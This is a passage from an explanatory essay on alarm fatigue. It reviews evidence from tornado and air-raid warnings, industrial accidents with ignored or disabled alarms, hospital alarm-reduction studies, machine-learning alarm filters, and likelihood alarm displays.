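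People in counties with more false warnings were less likely to have protected themselves, in particular by sheltering. But they didn't seem to know that their counties had more false warnings. Asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, though more than half of warnings were false in most areas. People's ratings didn't predict what they did, and they didn't predict the actual share of false warnings once other differences were taken into account.

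Part of the reason may be that people define "false alarm" differently. When asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that had no justification, such as one based on a spotter's mistake or a lie. Someone using the second definition could receive five warnings without a tornado and truthfully report no false alarms.

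For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 adults online in 12 southeastern US states, in two pairs of surveys with slightly different questions. On average, 87% or 88% of the tornado warnings in a respondent's county had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Respondents' estimates of the percentage of false warnings averaged less than 40%, and the correlation between the estimated and actual percentages was almost exactly zero.

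In these surveys, the actual share did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. The table shows the results of both studies on the same scale, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors and p-values.

| Study | What people did | Change in odds per 10-point rise in the false share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Took any protective action | −18% | −29% to −6% |
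| Trainor and colleagues | Sheltered, rather than doing nothing | −39% | −52% to −23% |
| Lim and colleagues, first pair of surveys | Took action | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, second pair of surveys | Took action | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The results of Lim and colleagues are precise enough to rule out a decrease of 18%, so a small sample does not explain why the two studies disagree. Either the effect differs between the two populations or at least one of the studies is misleading.

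There are good reasons to doubt the effect in the telephone survey. Everyone in a county has the same share of false alarms, so the comparison rests on only 17 values. The analysis appears to treat the 804 answers as independent, which would make the intervals too narrow. It also doesn't adjust for tornado strength. The events ranged from false alarms to tornadoes in the second-highest category, and people have more reason to shelter from a violent tornado than from a weak one.

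The measure Trainor and colleagues used is also somewhat circular, because it averaged each county's share of false warnings over three years that included the year of the event itself. A real tornado lowered that share and also gave residents a reason to shelter. This could matter a good deal, since counties receive few warnings. The southeastern counties in the later surveys averaged about 12.6 in five years. At that rate, a county gets seven or eight warnings in three years, and a single true one changes its false share by about 13 points.

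The online surveys have the opposite weakness, because their measure of behavior may be too vague to reveal an effect. Respondents recalled a tornado that may have happened long ago, and "action" included collecting supplies as well as going to a safe place. Trainor and colleagues asked sooner after the event and found the largest effect on sheltering, the action that saves lives.

In the survey by Lim and colleagues, respondents who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten-point increase in their estimate. People who shelter may be more likely to notice when nothing happens, which is a more plausible explanation than distrust making people shelter. Respondents who considered the alerts accurate were also more likely to have acted, so perhaps both answers partly reflect how much attention someone pays to warnings.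 However, Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

Respondents asked how they felt after a false warning mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. About 44% agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and some evidently agreed with both statements.

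Fifty-five percent said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. They may not have time to do this before a tornado hits, and an earthquake leaves even less time. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) describes how people in Turkey responded to phone alerts during a 2025 earthquake. Those who felt strong shaking were far more likely to protect themselves than those who felt little or none. People were also much more likely to protect themselves if the alert came before the shaking, and most of those alerted after it began did nothing. People were evidently willing to act on the alert before they could confirm it. The survey did not test the effect of earlier false alarms.

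### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used phone locations rather than surveys, which depend on what people remember and choose to report. They analyzed 3,256 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022, with data from about 17 million devices, roughly 60% of Ukraine's mobile devices. For each alert, they compared how far the phones moved in the ten minutes before it and the 30 minutes after it.

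Movement rose sharply after an alert, as one would expect if people were hurrying to shelter. The response was strongest in the first months of the war and clearly weaker from July to September.

Two tests by Van Dijcke and colleagues suggest that finding shelter closer by does not fully explain why people moved less. In the first months, phones dropped in altitude after an alert, which suggests that people went underground. This drop later disappeared, so people had not replaced running to a distant shelter with going down to the basement. They might instead have followed official advice to stay indoors with two walls between themselves and the street. But the response declined almost as much among people whose phones were at least 100 meters from home or on the move throughout, and who therefore could not have just stayed at home.

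Many alerts were not followed by an attack in the area, so Van Dijcke and colleagues tested whether the decline was a cry-wolf effect. They split the alerts at the median by how many local alerts had been false in the previous 14, seven or three days. The response fell by a similar amount in both halves, whereas a cry-wolf effect should have made it fall faster among people who had recently received more false alerts.

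The time people had spent under alert did make a difference. Early in the war, people responded equally in places with long and short recent exposure to alerts. In the later months, the response fell further where alerts had taken up more of the previous three weeks, although Van Dijcke and colleagues call this difference marginal. They conclude that the decline was caused by alert fatigue, not by people's judgment of how reliable the alerts were.

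The evidence that the response fell is very good, but the evidence that false alerts did not cause the fall is weaker. The researchers used news reports of attacks to judge whether an alert was false, but residents of a large region may not have known whether anything had been hit 100 kilometers away. If most alerts were false in both halves, the comparison has the same problem as the one between children's monitors in Philadelphia, where everyone had already had ample opportunity to learn that alarms rarely mattered. People may also have formed their view of the alerts over months rather than over the previous two weeks.

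Responses may also decline with long exposure for reasons other than tiredness or inattention. The median alert lasted an hour, and one in a hundred lasted more than four and a half hours. Someone who sheltered through every alert would lose their job or their sleep, so complying gets harder as the hours add up, even if the danger stays the same. The danger may also have fallen. By the last phase, Russian forces had largely stopped advancing or were losing ground in some regions, and many of the people most afraid of the bombing had presumably left. Either change would reduce the population's response to alerts, even if repetition did not change how individuals responded.

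Evacuation messages offer a clearer example of a response falling for reasons other than distrust. The Living Library's *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS* summarizes a study in which phone connections in a warned area fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alerts, while later messages had less and less effect. By then, many people willing to leave had probably gone. A declining response is alarm fatigue only if the people receiving later alerts still have action to take.

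Ukrainians still heard the alerts even as their overall response declined. Around national holidays such as Independence Day, the government sent additional nationwide warnings that it had credible intelligence about Russian operations. On those days, people responded about 50% more strongly to ordinary local alerts than to similar alerts in the same period. Habituation can't easily explain a response that returns when people have a new reason to be afraid. But the holidays may also have changed how people moved for other reasons, and Van Dijcke and colleagues present the holiday result as suggestive. People at the front line also responded about twice as strongly as people 275 kilometers from it.

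Based on the relationship between movement after alerts and casualties early in the war, the public's response to alerts prevented an estimated 1,269 to 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of the number that occurred. If people had kept responding as they did at first, another 8% to 15% of the actual casualties, or roughly 290 to 540, could have been avoided. These estimates assume that moving after an alert kept people safe, and that it protected them as well in September as it had in March.

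## Accident reports on ignored and disabled alarms

Radar tracks and phone data cover hundreds or thousands of alerts, and nothing bad followed most of them. Accident investigators start with an explosion or a crash and work out which alarms sounded, who heard them and what those people did. An investigation can trace how an ignored or disabled alarm led to harm. It can't show how often ignoring or disabling an alarm leads to harm, because nobody investigates when an operator ignores an alarm and nothing goes wrong.

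An ignored alarm in an accident report also doesn't show by itself that ignoring it contributed to the accident. If a plant's operators ignore 90% of alarms, about 90% of the accidents that set off an alarm will involve an ignored one, even if answering it would never have helped. The useful part of a report is the investigators' reasoning about what a response would have changed.

### The Milford Haven explosion

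On July 24, 1994, lightning disrupted a refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Over the next few hours, a vessel that separates liquid from waste gas overfilled, and the explosion that followed caused about £48 million in damage.

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a five-hour barrage of alarms in the control room. For several hours, alarms came at a rate of more than one every two to three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former HSE inspector. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms. Even if they had divided them evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out its cause and act.

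Several operators failed to notice the liquid building up. Most of the system's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, including many that only gave information, so the priorities did not help operators find the alarms that mattered.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, HSE's summary of the accident, reports that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. HSE did not blame earlier false alarms. The summary also lists a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, screens without an overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators would still have had a misleading valve reading, but they would have had time to consider where the liquid was going.

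### How an alarm flood differs from the cry-wolf effect

Milford Haven is the standard example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example rate, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

An operator facing a flood of alarms still trusts them but doesn't have time to respond to them all. In the cry-wolf effect, an operator has learned to distrust alarms and may ignore even a single one on a quiet night, which an operator whose only problem is floods will answer.

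The calculations in the first section treated each alarm as a separate case, but temperatures, flows and levels in a plant depend on each other, so one failure can set off hundreds of correct alarms. Raising the PPV therefore does little about alarm floods. During a flood, an operator needs to know which alarms came first and which can wait.

People facing a flood of alarms often stop using them altogether. Bransby and Jenkinson (1997), in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries*, reported on a survey of British control rooms for HSE. The full report opens with an invented story, reprinted in Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, about an operator called Reg. More than 30 alarms a minute come in while Reg tries to save a production unit. He keeps silencing the noise and doesn't open the alarm list for half an hour. By then it runs to eight pages, and he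 misses a high-level alarm halfway down the fifth. Bransby and Jenkinson based Reg's use of the alarms on reported incidents and on one plant shutdown that they watched.

On September 25, 1998, explosions at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people, injured eight and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports that investigations showed operators routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 on a normal day and 8,500 during one incident, or about 12 a minute over a 12-hour shift. The report concludes that the operators had little choice but to ignore alarms.

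The flood of alarms is a convincing explanation for the day with 8,500. But 300 to 400 a day is only two or three every ten minutes, which an operator could at least look at. If the operators also ignored alarms on normal days, distrust or habit is a better explanation. The official inquiry mainly blamed Esso's failure to teach its operators about the danger they faced.

Distrust of alarms can also be part of the official procedure. When a fire broke out on a train in the Channel Tunnel in 1996, the operators' written instructions for responding to the alarm began with checking that it was not false. Foord reports that this check and a shortage of staff contributed to a significant delay before the train driver learned of the fire. The investigators recommended removing the check.

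The students in the chemical plant experiments did well by checking, because the delay didn't make a container's problem worse. Checking took the same few seconds whether the alarm was true or false. A fire keeps growing during the check, so the delay is dangerous if the alarm is true.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Bransby and Jenkinson visited 15 chemical and power plants and surveyed 96 control room operators. They found significant shortcomings in a number of the plants' alarm systems. Very few sites had a written response for every alarm, although a nuclear power station did. At one petrochemical plant, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week, or about once every 11 minutes.

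The survey became the basis for a guide, EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published in 1999. The International Society of Automation later adopted similar limits in its standard ISA-18.2. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* compares them:

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 per 10 minutes is the goal, 2 are manageable, 5 are probably too many | 1 to 2 per 10 minutes |
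| After an upset | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes are manageable, more than 20 are hard to cope with | Fewer than 10 in any 10 minutes |

At Milford Haven the rate in the last minutes was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes, or 125 for each operator.

Many plants exceed the limits. The Energy Institute sets EEMUA's recommendations beside figures from Matrikon, a company that sold alarm management software:

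| Measure | EEMUA | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Alarms that stay on, on average | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

A company that sells a remedy has a reason to describe the problem as large, and the priority shares are identical in all four industries, so they look more like one estimate than four measurements. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, cites Bransby and Jenkinson's work for an industry average of two to four alarms per ten minutes, while the daily totals in the table imply six to fourteen.

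If the peak figures are roughly right, though, alarm floods nearly as bad as the one at Milford Haven are common, and very few end in an explosion. An accident report can't show this because it covers only the flood that ended in an accident. Automatic shutdown systems and relief valves presumably prevent accidents in most of the others.

The limits also apply to all alarms, useful or not. EEMUA 191 has a separate questionnaire for assessing usefulness, in which operators sort alarms into five categories, from those that need action to nuisance alarms. Atkinson tested whether operators agree in their ratings. In a simulator, 13 qualified operators from one plant rated the same 28 alarms in the same situation, and six rated 23 alarms in another exercise.

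The operators barely agreed with one another. Their agreement in the two exercises was 0.18 and 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually require about 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. For one alarm, two operators said it needed action, three said it needed a check, three said it was worth noting and five said it was of little use. With this much disagreement, a plant that wants to remove its useless alarms must first decide whose opinion to follow.

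A plant can also meet a limit on the alarm rate by switching alarms off. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation comparing EEMUA 191 with the international standard IEC 62682, therefore includes a target of zero unauthorized alarm suppressions.

### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from a blowout exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Three months later, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that someone had set the general alarm to "inhibited". The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) explains that in this mode the control panel would show a problem but would not sound an alarm throughout the rig.

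Williams said he had found the setting about a year earlier. Supervisors told him that the rig's managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

Williams thought that a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion, according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010). Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed his account. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that the company produced statements from crew members who had heard alarms. Transocean also released part of an April inspection report, which found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced.

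These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A working detector can send its reading to a panel that is set not to sound the general alarm, and Williams himself said the system was still monitoring conditions. Crew members could also have heard other alarms, or heard the general alarm only after the explosion. The inspection report is evidence that the detectors worked, but it doesn't settle whether the general alarm would have sounded automatically.

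The setting mattered because it left a person to sound the general alarm. Atkinson describes multiple gas alarms going off at once on the bridge, where the operator on duty had 18 months' experience. The operator was supposed to evaluate them and sound the general alarm, but they were overwhelming, and the general alarm did not sound before the explosion. If both accounts are right, earlier false alarms led managers to remove an automatic warning, and an alarm flood then kept the operator from giving that warning manually in time.

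The evidence that false alarms were the motive is Williams's recollection of what supervisors said. The U.S. Coast Guard's *DWH Macondo* quotes the official investigators' broader conclusion that the disaster began with the failure to prevent the blowout, and that numerous deficiencies in the rig's systems, together with acts and omissions by Transocean and its crew, made it harder to limit the damage. An earlier alarm could not have stopped the blowout, but it might have given people time to get away from the gas.

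### The inhibited warning at Guam

The role of the disabled alarm is clearer in the crash of Korean Air Flight 801 on August 6, 1997. The Boeing 747 was approaching Guam at night in rain when it flew into a hill about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

Guam's air traffic control had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which should have alerted a controller that the plane was too low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had inhibited it because of nuisance warnings. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but the FAA had blocked warnings within 54 nautical miles, so it worked only in the outermost mile.

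In its 2000 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the crew's mistakes as the probable cause. The captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach, and the other two crew members had not monitored it effectively. The captain's fatigue and the airline's training contributed to those failures. The board also found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by inhibiting the warning. A simulation showed that the controller would otherwise have received an alert 64 seconds before the crash.

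Unlike Deepwater Horizon, this case has a calculation of what the missing alarm would have done. It is still uncertain whether the controller would have noticed the alert and radioed the crew, and whether the crew would have climbed. In the last seconds, a warning system on the plane called out that it was descending too fast, and the first officer replied that the descent rate was fine. But a minute would have been plenty of time to abandon the landing, and a warning from the controller would have been harder to dismiss than another automated callout.

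The FAA had a problem with nuisance warnings, but controllers tend to respond quickly to altitude warnings even though most are unnecessary. Inhibiting these warnings at Guam therefore removed an alert that controllers elsewhere still used.

### Why disabling is worse than ignoring

Operators have often ignored alarms before they take the more dangerous step of disabling them. *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard handbook on industrial accidents quoted by the Energy Institute, says that too many alarms discredit the whole system, so the operator disregards many of them and "may even disable the devices which signal the alarms."

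When one person ignores an alarm, somebody else can still answer it. Suppose three people hear an alarm and each ignores 90% of alarms, independently of the others. At least one will answer 27% of the time, since 1 − 0.9³ is 0.27. People who work together probably distrust the same alarms, so the real share would be lower. If one of the three disables the alarm, the share is zero because the others never hear it.

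People can also ignore alarms selectively. The nurses in Philadelphia were slow to answer most alarms but hurried to those for lethal heart rhythms. Switching off an alarm means deciding in advance to ignore it every time, including on other people's shifts. Atkinson's operators disagreed so much about which alarms were useful that anyone who removed the ones they considered worthless would probably have removed some that a colleague relied on.

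The greatest danger of switching off an alarm is that people who don't know it is off will keep taking its silence as a sign of safety. When the detector in the first section was on and stayed silent, the chance of danger was 1 in 94,906. If someone switches it off, it is silent whether or not there is danger, so the chance of danger is 1 in 1,000, about 95 times as high. People who know it is off can go back to watching for danger.

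People often don't know that an alarm has been disabled. Foord describes a liquefied natural gas plant where operators had to reset each alarm by hand before it could sound again. They deliberately left irritating alarms unreset, without following any formal procedure, and nothing would then show the next shift that those alarms were off.

Alarms and automatic shutdowns can also stop working without anyone meaning to disable them. Before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, staff knew that the level measurements in a storage tank were faulty, which made its high-level alarm unreliable. The depot had just replaced a second device, meant to shut off the flow at a still higher level, with a new design. According to Foord, nobody on site realized that the new device would slip into its test position unless correctly locked. The tank overflowed without any warning, though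 false alarms played no part in either device's failure.

Disabling an alarm is sometimes sensible. An alarm on equipment that is out of service only adds noise, and removing one that people already ignore completely may help them notice others. Plants can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, or suppress it temporarily under a formal procedure. ABB lists shelving and shift handover among the procedures needed under IEC 62682. A record of suppressed alarms that the next shift reads removes much of the danger, because people then know which alarms will stay silent even if something is wrong.

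### Counting alarm-related deaths

In April 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued an alert about medical alarms. The commission's database contained 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. Eighty of the patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay.

Alarms that staff had inappropriately turned off contributed to 36 of the events, more than any other listed problem with the alarms themselves. Inadequate or missing alarm systems contributed to 30, alarms that were not audible everywhere to 25, and improper settings to 21. An event could have several causes.

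Hospitals' reports are mostly voluntary, and the Joint Commission warns that it learns of only a small proportion of these events. The database is also for serious harm, and a hospital has little reason to report an unanswered alarm if the patient was fine. The 82% death rate among reported patients therefore doesn't show how often missed alarms are fatal.

The total depends heavily on who collects the reports. The same alert cites 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010 in a database kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or about 103 a year, compared with 23 a year in the Joint Commission's figures. The FDA requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Neither number is a good estimate of the true one, because many deaths go unreported and a report to the FDA doesn't establish that the device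 was responsible.

For a 2003 study, James Bliss searched US aviation databases for alarm-related accidents and incidents. Such databases can show what kinds of alarms are involved when something goes wrong, but they omit the warnings that pilots heard and safely disregarded, so in aviation too, event counts can't give the risk per ignored alarm.

Accident reports leave out the total number of alarms, which is very large in hospitals. The monitors in San Francisco produced 381,560 audible alarms in a single month, whereas the Joint Commission received 98 reports from the whole country in three and a half years. Ignoring an average alarm must therefore be very unlikely to kill anyone, even if only one death in a hundred was reported. But nurses have to decide how to respond to individual alarms, and the 98 reports don't help them identify the ones that would be deadly to ignore.

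## Trials of fewer and better alarms

Observational studies in hospitals can't settle whether frequent alarms cause slow responses, because nurses who receive many alarms may also have sicker patients. A trial that changes the alarms is a better test. If false alarms make people respond less, removing most of them should make people respond more.

Many hospitals have tried to reduce their alarms, but researchers have mostly measured the number of alarms that remain. That number is almost certain to fall when a hospital widens its alarm limits, whether or not nurses respond faster or patients do better. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and concluded that such programs may improve some measures of noise and alarms, but found little direct evidence about how well staff monitor patients or whether improvements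 last.

### Wider limits and short delays

The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a US study in which adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15% reduced nonactionable alarms by 43% without compromising patient safety. The reduction is believable, but safety is hard to establish because missed alarms rarely lead to harm. Even if a study of 300 patients found no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1%.

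A short delay also removes many alarms, because many drops in oxygen end on their own. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, cite reductions of 50% with a 15-second delay and 70% with a 19-second delay. The monitor then waits out short drops, as nurses in the Dutch newborn unit were already doing. But every true alarm also sounds 15 or 19 seconds later, so a patient in danger gets help sooner only if the nurse's response time falls by more than the delay.

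One wearable monitor for general wards waits much longer before giving an alert. According to *From perception to response*, a patient's heart rate, breathing rate or temperature must stay outside its limits for at least 14 minutes. The monitor then alerts the nurse's mobile device repeatedly until someone acknowledges it. Patients had a median of 4.5 alerts a day, compared with the 187 audible alarms per bed in San Francisco. A 14-minute delay would be dangerous for low oxygen levels, which this device didn't measure. In another study in the same review, 52% of patients recovering from abdominal surgery had an oxygen level below 85% for more than ten minutes. Studies of these wearable systems did not consistently report whether anyone acted on the abnormalities detected, so they provide little evidence on whether sending alerts to a phone improves the response.

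Hospitals can also let nurses tailor alarm limits to each patient. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes software that detects when a nurse keeps silencing the same alarm and suggests adjusting its limit, though the nurse still makes the change. More than half of the nurses who used it viewed it positively, but that doesn't show that they answered the remaining alarms faster.

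### Whether people respond more

*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* reports a simulator experiment that seems to favor adapting alarm settings to the patient. Fifteen nurses and nursing assistants received 18 alarms at the default settings and answered 69% of them. Another 15 received 11 alarms at the adapted settings and answered 87%. Of the alarms they answered, the default group handled 9.5% incorrectly and the other group 2.6%.

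However, the new settings removed only nonactionable alarms, reducing them from ten to three, while both groups received the same eight actionable alarms. If everyone answered all eight actionable alarms and 44% of the others, the default group would answer 69% of its alarms and the other group 85%. That would account for nearly the whole difference, even though nobody had become more responsive to either kind of alarm. To show that removing nonactionable alarms improves the response to actionable ones, researchers have to report responses to the two kinds separately.

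Yousefinya and colleagues observed an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after workshops on alarm settings, electrodes and equipment. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that nurses answered rose from 43% to 62%.

The improvement is smaller than it seems. The number of alarms that nurses answered rose only from 299 to 324, and part of that increase came from nurses taking over from assistants and other staff. The share of alarms answered by any staff member rose from 57% to 66%. The researchers also counted 267 true alarms after the workshops, compared with 142 before. Training shouldn't nearly double the number of real abnormalities, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period, which would give nurses another reason to respond. The study had no control group to rule this out.

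In an Israeli hospital, response and alarm numbers moved in the same direction. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) studied two intensive care units that gave nurses the authority, previously held by doctors, to set monitor limits. Pairs of observers recorded alarms in half-hour sessions before and after the change. They counted any visible reaction as a response, even a glance at the monitor.

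| Unit | Alarms per session, before | Alarms per session, after | Monitor alarms with a response, before | Monitor alarms with a response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 23 | 11 | 64% | 45% |
| Children's | 13 | 20 | 65% | 69% |

The alarm counts include ventilators and pumps, while the response rates cover only monitor alarms that sounded when no staff member was at the bedside. The fall in the adult unit was statistically significant and the rise in the children's unit was not. (The paper's abstract gives the adult rate as unchanged at 50%, which contradicts its results.)

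The adult unit's lack of improvement is only weak evidence against the idea that fewer alarms make staff more responsive, because the two rounds of observation were about 18 months apart and the unit barely adopted the new practice. Only 17% of its nurses said they regularly set limits themselves afterwards, compared with 10% before.

Nurses can also respond faster without a large drop in alarms. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Istanbul intensive care unit. After 15 days, average response times had fallen from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, 36 to 30 for medium-priority ones, and 13 to 10 for critical ones. Repeated alarms fell by only 8% to 10%, so the checklist probably worked mainly by reminding nurses what to do.

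Three other units served as controls, and their response times hardly changed. Several of their results were identical before and after, including an average of 56.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 24.6. Two separate days of observation would almost never produce such a match, so the comparison is hard to trust.

The most rigorous of these hospital studies added alerts instead of removing them. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (2026) reports a randomized trial that compared continuous monitoring with alerts to nurses against the usual periodic checks in patients recovering from surgery on general wards. Periods of low oxygen were shorter with the alerts, presumably because nurses responded, most often by giving oxygen. The trial was too small to detect an effect on complications. Trials of alarm reduction could also randomize alarm systems and measure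 what happens to patients.

### Filters that hide false alarms

Machine learning could reduce false alarms without widening alarm limits, by examining the signal behind each alarm and suppressing alarms that look false. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (2026) applies this approach to alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a heart rhythm for which false alarms are especially common. Earlier programs relied on hand-picked features of the signal and could miss subtler patterns.

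A filter will also suppress some true alarms. If it suppresses a share x of them, and the share of the remaining true alarms that nurses answer changes from r to r′, patients benefit only if

(1 − x)r′ > r

If nurses answer 90% of true alarms and a filter suppresses 5% of true alarms, nurses must answer about 95% of the remaining ones to respond to as many as before. If they answer only half without the filter, they need to answer about 53% of the remaining ones. Filters are therefore most useful where the response is poor, and a hospital needs to know both its response rate and how many true alarms a filter suppresses to choose one sensibly.

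Some studies of alarm filters don't make suppressed true alarms a main outcome. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (2025) used data from 140 US clinics to study a filter that checks recordings from heart monitors implanted under the skin and hides the episodes it judges false from clinicians. Its primary outcomes were nonactionable alerts, workload and staffing costs. The developers had tested the filter on recordings classified by experts, but in daily use clinicians can't notice a true episode that the filter has hidden. Someone has to review a sample of the hidden episodes to find such mistakes.

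A more accurate monitor may also give more alarms, as happened in *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* (2025):

| Alarms | Standard monitor, true | Standard monitor, false | AI-enhanced monitor, true | AI-enhanced monitor, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 12 | 8 | 364 | 1 |
| Lower priority | 399 | 182 | 1,685 | 194 |

The positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were true) was 91% for the AI-enhanced system and 68% for the standard one, but the AI-enhanced system gave nearly four times as many alarms. Of its 364 true high-priority alarms, 361 were for a very fast but otherwise normal heart rhythm. If nurses had to act on few of these, the AI-enhanced system would reduce distrust but increase overload.

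The standard monitor also gave four correct alarms for pauses in the heartbeat and three for runs of premature beats, while the AI-enhanced monitor gave no correct alarms of either type. The AI-enhanced monitor may have labeled the same events differently, since it gave 850 correct alarms for missed beats and the standard monitor gave 16. It may instead have failed to give alarms for those events.

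### Making alarms seem more reliable

Changing what people believe about an alarm is easier than improving the alarm. James Bliss, Mariea Dunn and a colleague named Fuller tested this approach in 1995 with three groups of 20 people. They either overstated to participants how often the alarms were true or made the alarms more urgent.

Even if a false claim persuades people to answer more alarms, it doesn't help them tell which ones are true. At a PPV of 0.25, someone who can't check the alarms will make three extra needless responses for each extra true alarm they answer. If missed dangers are bad enough to justify those needless responses, an employer can honestly say so and ask people to respond.

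People would also soon discover the lie. Suppose a hospital tells nurses that 75% of alarms are true when only 25% are. There is a 78% chance that at most three of the first ten alarms will be true. If the hospital's claim were correct, the chance would be only about 1 in 285. Nurses would then have good reason to doubt the hospital's next announcement, even an honest one that the monitors had been repaired. They also need an accurate idea of the PPV to decide which alarms to check.

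Designers can make an alarm more urgent without misleading operators, but urgency is useful only if other alarms are less urgent. At Milford Haven, too few alarms had a lower priority.

### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

An ordinary alarm shows only that the detector's score passed the threshold, so a borderline case and an obvious one trigger the same alarm. In 1988, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display, which has several levels to show how probable the danger is. The simplest version adds a second, higher threshold. A score between the two thresholds gives a warning, and a score above both gives an alarm.

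Sorkin and his colleagues tested only four people. In an experiment published in 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey tested 60 in the simulated chemical plant. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, summarizes the results for those who couldn't check the containers. With an ordinary alarm that had a PPV of 0.43, people answered about 70% of alerts. The likelihood display gave the same number of alerts but divided them into alarms with a PPV of 0.88 and warnings with a PPV of 0.29. People answered 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, or 47% of all alerts.

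The display therefore made people ignore more alerts, but mostly ones that were probably false. In a block of 100 containers, both systems gave 68 alerts, of which about 29 were true. At the average response rates, people with the ordinary alarm would act on about 20 of the 29 bad containers and needlessly repair 27 good ones. People with the likelihood display would act on 18 or 19 of the bad ones and repair about 13 good ones.

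When people could check containers, those with the ordinary alarm checked 92% of alerts. Those with the likelihood display checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and acted on the other alarms immediately. Both groups made equally few mistakes, but people with the likelihood display completed more chemical orders.

Wiczorek and colleagues then tested displays with different numbers of levels on 44 students who could not check. The four-level display separated warnings that were more likely to be correct (PPV 0.5) from those that were less likely (PPV 0.18). The last two columns are calculated from the average number of responses and the PPV at each level.

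| System | Alerts answered, of 68 | Bad containers repaired, of 29 | Good containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Alarm and one kind of warning | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| Alarm and two kinds of warning | 29 | 20 | 9 |

The reduction in needless repairs was statistically significant for both displays, but the difference in missed dangers was not.

Students with the four-level display answered 12 of the 18 more likely warnings but only one of the 34 less likely ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had treated the display as an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. If so, the extra levels might be unnecessary.

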